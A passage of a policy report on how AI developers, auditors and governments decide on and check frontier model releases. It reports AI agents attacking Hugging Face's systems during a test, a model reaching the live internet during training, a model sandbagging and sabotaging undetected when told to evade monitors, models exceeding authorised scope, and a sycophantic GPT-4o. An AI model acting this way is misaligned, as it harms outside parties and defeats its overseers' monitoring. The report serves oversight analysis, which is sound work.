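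Other firms and individuals can modify a model too, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) discuss in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Their changes may, intentionally or not, weaken the original safeguards or make the model more capable. For example, a company that improves a model's knowledge of chemistry for drug research could also make it more useful to a poisoner. The original developer can't predict every such change.

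Governments could regulate these downstream developers directly, but there are many of them, from individuals to multinationals, and most of their changes are harmless. The law could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting risky modifications. Fewer companies would have to comply, but a cautious developer might forbid useful changes, and the regulator might be unable to act directly if the limits failed. A government could also rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and adding duties for original developers when governments regulate them. They would regulate downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

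This seems right for hosted models, because the original developer can refuse a training request or close an account. That control is much weaker once the weights are public.

### Open weights and foreign releases

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them in private, so a regulator may not know that a dangerous version exists. The original developer can do no more than make the model's safeguards harder to remove before release. Williams and colleagues therefore expect modifications to be riskier when the weights are available.

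A veto over a leading hosted model therefore delays access to its abilities until an open model catches up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to its own agents' abilities. If that takes six months, control over the hosted model protects people for at most six months, and much of the lasting benefit comes from the software flaws that defenders repair in the meantime. A regulator that holds back a model without giving defenders access to it would waste much of that time.

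Foreign releases also limit national control. Car approval works reasonably well country by country because an unapproved car can't hurt anyone in Britain unless somebody brings it there. But an attacker can use a model released in one country to break into a hospital's computers in another, and the hospital's government may have no authority over the developer, the attacker or the server. A company that stays out of the EU market, and so outside the AI Act, can still release a model that criminals use against Europeans.

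National rules are more effective when the harm falls on the user. A government that wants to keep an unsafe companion chatbot away from children can fine the company, tell app stores to remove the app or block its website. Some people will get around the block, but most won't bother. A few determined users may be enough to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so a national veto protects people much less from those harms.

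### What the tests can't measure

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in 2026, but cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law set a limit at 40 hours, nobody could use this test to tell whether a new model had crossed it. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend a week or more on each one to find out how long it takes.

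Harder tests can also be more dangerous to run. The hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers in other organisations' systems. Testers need problems that the best models can't yet solve, since otherwise every model gets full marks. But OpenAI's experience suggests that testers should also give the model an acceptable way to stop.

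A model's behaviour may depend on how it interprets the test. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the answer the test asked for. They carried on for days because they had read about the test online and concluded that the answer alone would not earn full credit, though in OpenAI's version it would have. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, then reasoned that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

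### Is partial control still worth having?

Release control can be useful even if it misses all of this. Release gives a model to far more people, including some who want to cause harm, and the 2026 incidents before release did limited damage. Take the worked example from the debate over approval, in which a release is worth 10 and a dangerous model, one in every 50, causes harm of 1,000. Suppose now that a quarter of that harm occurs inside the company before any release decision. With no regulator, society still expects to lose 10. With a regulator whose test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the expected result is:

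10 × 0.886 − 0.02 × (250 + 0.2 × 750) = 8.86 − 8 = +0.86

The same test produced a gain of 4.9 when all the harm came after release. Approval is still much better than nothing in this example, but most of the remaining harm now occurs before the regulator decides. A better test would help less than making training and testing safer.

Oversight could begin earlier, as *Certified Safe* and the FRONTIER Act both envisage. The incident of 20 September suggests what an inspector could check. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* that its safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the alarm was of little use without a working shutdown. An inspector could trigger a false alarm and time how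 long the run takes to stop, which is far easier than judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

An inspector could also require a developer to test, before a large training run, whether AI agents can escape from their restricted environments. OpenAI ran such a test before it resumed training on 1 October. Teams of agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, but the test can't prove that no flaws remain. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

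No agency could approve every run, since OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of them. Aviation offers a more practical model, because the FAA certifies the factory separately from the aircraft design and does not supervise every step of assembly. An AI regulator could likewise approve the computer systems in which a developer trains and tests its most capable models, and require a new inspection after a serious escape. The rule would also have to cover outside testing firms, because the open connection in Anthropic's case was in its partner's test environment.

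## How do AI developers decide whether to release a model?

Where no regulator approves AI releases, the people who can stop one mostly work for the developer. They follow a frontier safety framework, the company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it requires before going ahead. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

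### How OpenAI gets from a test to a launch

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI wrote it to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

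OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

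OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. They decide in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

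The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a test score alone.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group receives a second report that sets out each way the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or proposes tighter conditions. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't define that standard with a number. A critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

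The advisory group has no veto. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) reported before that year's Paris AI summit that the committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major model releases.

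OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for some of the same risks. Its risk tiers cover the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, linked levels of capability to the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Under the May 2025 version, a new model went through a preliminary assessment and, if necessary, a fuller one. Staff then wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

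Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and had no adequate way to prevent this. It would have had to stop under the original pledge, but version 3.0 would let it continue if a rival were close behind.

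The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. But frontier developers are seldom far ahead for long, so a promise that depends on a significant lead may rarely apply. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That leaves the decision to the company, although the original pledge was meant to limit its discretion.

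Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Such reports are useful partly because fixed thresholds had become hard to apply, and a strict rule does little if nobody can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

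Version 3.2 gave new powers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. None of the changes Anthropic lists up to version 3.3 (May 2026) gives the trust a veto over a release.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", test results that suggest a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve, according to the 2025 policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The policy gives three councils as examples and joins them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them must agree or what happens if they disagree.

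| | Who assesses the model | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which only advises | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic (2025 text) | Staff, in a report with recommendations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the trust can ask for an outside review but has no veto |
| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Staff, who test against alert thresholds | One or more internal councils approve the response plan | Google's management, as owner |

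### A small safety case

A safety case is an argument that one model is safe enough in one setting, whereas a framework applies to all of a company's models. UN rules also require safety cases from makers of driverless cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industrial accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, after which critics argued that companies were following design rules without examining the safety of the whole system. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it isn't.

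Suppose a developer wants to let anyone with an account use a hosted model with strong hacking skills. The example below is invented except for one figure from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Hosted access for six months, with advanced hacking features switched off |
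| Claim | An outsider cannot use the model to build an attack on a well-protected system |
| Argument | The attacker would have to get past the model's own refusals and then a separate filter, before staff notice and close the account |
| Evidence | The model refuses 91.5% of such requests, and the filter stops 90% of harmful requests in its own test |
| Weakest link | The filter may do worse on the particular requests that fooled the model |

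If the two layers fail independently, one request gets through both with a probability of 0.085 × 0.1 = 0.0085, or less than 1%. But an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0085)^100 ≈ 57%.

A trick that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter stops only half of the requests that get past the model, the chance of success per attempt rises to 4.25%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99%. Closing the account after ten attempts lowers the risk to 8% in the first case and 35% in the second, provided the attacker doesn't open another account. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer to test all the layers together against the same attackers, because three good results from separate tests would not support the claim.

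A safety case differs from a check that the company followed its framework. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to also justify the framework's thresholds, because a company can follow every rule and still have set a threshold at the wrong level.

Buhl and colleagues' own sketch sets the acceptable risk at less than a one in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A rule of thumb from car testing divides three by the failure rate to find how much failure-free operation would demonstrate it. Here that is about 30 million years, so a developer has to argue indirectly. It can argue that a weak model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and they accept that nobody yet knows how to establish either reliably.

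Safety cases also have critics in other industries, who say they create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

### Builders, risk staff and auditors

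Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among "three lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who build and sell the product. At an AI developer, these include researchers, who can stop a training run, and product managers, who can decide not to propose a release. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They set limits and challenge the builders, and a company can give them the power to refuse a launch. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether everyone else did what they reported doing. They don't normally block a product, but they report to the board, which can.

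OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does the work of a second line of defense but cannot veto a release. Because its members come from across the company, some of them may also lead teams that build the models under review. Reporting lines matter because it is harder to object to a launch if the person who sets your pay is responsible for it. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. If so, they still report outside the product side of the company, whichever team they belong to.

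Timing also matters, because a risk officer who objects after training has finished is asking the company to give up a product it has already paid for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing much of the risk management work before the final training run.

The third line, internal audit, is the hardest to find in AI developers' published policies. The Preparedness Framework provides for regular outside audits of security controls and lets any employee report a suspected violation, but it does not describe an internal auditor for release decisions. Anthropic did something close to an internal audit in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the RSP. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from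 a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so those tests could have understated the model's abilities.

An independent auditor would look for this kind of failure, but Anthropic was reviewing itself, and it also judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, but a third line would have given the board a second opinion on it.

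### GPT-4o: testers' doubts and a three-day release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and it also promised to add a test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other results are good.

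OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days before the release, but the framework did not help because sycophancy falls outside its three categories. OpenAI's account describes the launch as a company decision without naming who made it. The testers who had doubts could not stop the launch, and the process gave more weight to what the company could measure.

### Mythos Preview: held back outside the rules

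In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released a filtered model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public only in June.

Anthropic announced this as a company decision, and according to the model's system card (the report on its testing), the RSP did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose to hold back, a freedom it had made explicit in its policy earlier that month. The case is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders were willing to give up sales, but it does little to show that the framework can make them do so. They may also have had other reasons, since a restricted launch advertises a model's power and needs less computing capacity than a public one.

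### Astra: 27 days from warning to release

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical hacking ability, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

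OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

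On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. Two days later it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities.

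OpenAI released Astra knowing that one safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, was less revealing than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. But it also seemed less inclined to misbehave. In tests with decoy targets and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI was relying more on the model's good behaviour while becoming less able to check it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate had to decide whether to accept that risk.

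The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It described safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI appears to have decided what safeguards a Critical model needs while one was waiting for release. In the standard risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses a particular risk.

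The product kept changing afterwards. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch called off

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the previous version for staying within scope, so an update may lose a safety property. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back and describes a safety review at each stage from research to release.

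The decision came during an 11-day halt to training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models after the incident of 20 September. OpenAI now uses safety cases that require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI accepts that these will slow releases. It also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, compared with about two and a half hours on 20 September.

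### Do companies really stop themselves?

On a favourable reading, these cases show that developers will accept real losses when their own tests find a problem. OpenAI gave up weeks of training, a good deal of computing power and a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required it to. On 30 November it said that its September pause had hurt it against competitors, according to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

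On an unfavourable reading, a company that writes its own rules can change them when they hurt its business. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years. OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards, but it dropped this limit in 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The same revision allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release, admit the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. However, OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. Revisions to the framework go through the same process as releases, so the chief executive has the final word on both unless the board steps in.

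Some revisions have made the rules stricter, mostly by adding scrutiny or technical controls, such as the new powers for Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's expanded monitoring. The revisions that loosened the rules changed when a company would have to stop, which is the point where commercial pressure is greatest.

Both readings fit the evidence, because it is still unknown whether a developer would keep its best model off the market for a year while a competitor sold an equivalent. No developer has yet publicly faced that choice. OpenAI held Astra for less than a month after its first warning, and Anthropic took under three months to offer the public a model of Mythos's class. Both companies expected to fix the problem and then sell the product. OpenAI seems to doubt that companies can hold back a model for longer on their own. In November it called for common rules that would require every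 leading developer to prove its safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies would not lose business.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The public learns about a release decision mainly when the company announces it, when someone tells a journalist, or when the product visibly goes wrong. Each of the four cases above came out in one of these ways. If a chief executive overrules the risk staff and nothing bad happens, outsiders will probably never hear of it, and they may not hear of a model that a company quietly abandoned as too dangerous.

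Suppose risk staff object to ten releases. Management delays two and announces both delays. It goes ahead with the other eight, one of which fails publicly. An outsider sees only the two delays and the failure, and concludes that management listens to its risk staff two times out of three, when the true figure is two out of ten. Outsiders could also underestimate how often management listens, if it usually gives in privately and only the failures become known.

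Better statistics would need a record of every objection and what happened to it. OpenAI already keeps part of such a record, since its framework has it document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to reveal when the chief executive rejected the group's advice.

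## Who checks the developer's decision from outside?

By December 2026, several kinds of outsiders had a partial view of American developers' release decisions, but none had a general right to veto a release. The table compares them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer, unlike a tester who gets a model for a few weeks before launch.

| Check | What it can see | Whom it tells | Who pays | Can it stop a release? |
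|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company's board committee | The developer | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The developer, and the public after redactions | Donors, in METR's case | No |
| Incident reports | Events that the developer notices and counts as incidents | State officials | The developer and taxpayers | No |
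| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | Managers, officials or the press | Nobody, though they risk their careers | No |
| Lawsuits | Documents that a court makes the company hand over | The court and often the public | Both sides | Only if a judge orders it |
| Insurers | What the developer discloses when it applies for cover | Usually nobody else | The developer, through premiums | No, but they can refuse cover |

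### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

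The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. Its controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

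The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, as designed, without addressing whether 90% is enough. The board committee could act on an unfavorable report because a board can overrule management, but the accord does not require the committee to see the report before a launch. It also does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government.

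The accord also names no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Six auditors could therefore use six methods, and outsiders would struggle to compare their findings.

CNA reported that on 3 December the White House set dates for some of this work. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. So the companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards for the auditors to check.

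According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the government announced no way to enforce any of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have met the milestones might face a consumer protection or shareholder lawsuit, but one that openly missed them would mainly suffer embarrassment. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

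### METR's staff at Anthropic

Developers have used outside testers for years, on terms that the developers largely set. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several outside teams early versions of the model to test, among other things, its hacking ability and whether it would deceive its overseers. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the test, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Readers can't tell from the post whether OpenAI changed it.

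On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a lasting place inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Before reaching terms, both companies bargained for significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

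Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public if it thinks a redaction was unjustified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

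Only METR has this much access. Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

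Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, and no law requires Anthropic to keep them or follow their advice.

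Outside reviewers who are free to publish sometimes contradict the developer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to unpublished material and concluded that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published this on 8 May, about three months after the model's release. METR criticised Anthropic's argument but did not find the model dangerous. Still, an aircraft maker whose argument failed in this way could not get its certificate, whereas Anthropic's model was already on sale.

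### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI started with a smaller trial, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, and both had an escort on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

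On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
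| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |

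Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the arrangement falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thought only two of the four would be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

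Apollo's right to publish is also limited. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. If no document records the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can only report that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

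UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for technical reasons, for security, or to protect intellectual property. Some of these limits are reasonable, since the assessors may soon work with a competitor. But trade secrets are often relevant to safety. For instance, the details of how OpenAI rewards a model in training may be commercially valuable and also the best clue to why the model misbehaves.

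Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated has so much say over it. That seems right about the scope but too harsh about the likely findings. Apollo's team will have months, while the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. Those researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than people, yet they still produced the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour.

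A bigger limitation is what the assessments cover. The first phase covers training and internal use, which a veto over releases would not cover. But the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None will therefore routinely learn whether the chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

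### Laws that require or regulate audits

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, a duty that New York dropped from its own law. Under this requirement, a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite auditors. But OpenAI launched two frontier models between July and September 2026, and at that pace a yearly audit could come after both launches. Annual audits are therefore more useful for checking whether a company keeps its rules than for stopping a particular model.

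AB 1405, one of two California bills from 2025 that deal with AI auditors, would require them to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that the law covers, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would identify the auditors to the state, but it wouldn't prove that they can test a frontier model.

SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models. Certification would be voluntary, and early versions of the bill encouraged it by giving developers some protection against lawsuits over injury and property damage. That protection might attract developers who would otherwise avoid scrutiny, but it could also lead developers to seek out the most lenient certifier and then face less risk from lawsuits. The state would have to withdraw the designation of certifiers that did poor work, so it would need officials able to recognise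 poor work.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice generally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they try but fail to find suitable evaluators. The company pays the evaluators, as in the accord, but includes the results in its report to the EU's AI Office. The office can therefore learn of a bad finding and demand changes, though normally only around launch or later.

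### What California needs to verify

SB 53 holds developers to safety rules they write themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes this as a reasonable starting point. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early, or leaving people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure gives officials evidence for later laws, provided somebody checks what the companies disclose.

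Singer and colleagues conclude that California has to strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Officials have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. A vague framework makes verification almost impossible. An auditor can't measure whether a company kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, but can easily check whether it tested every model for a named ability before launch, as promised.

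The list of contributors to *Trust but Verify* also shows how small this field is. By the time it was published, one contributor had joined Anthropic, another had joined OpenAI, and a third had joined the California office that receives incident reports. This is not evidence that the report is biased, but a state that wants experts with no ties to the developers will have few to choose from.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

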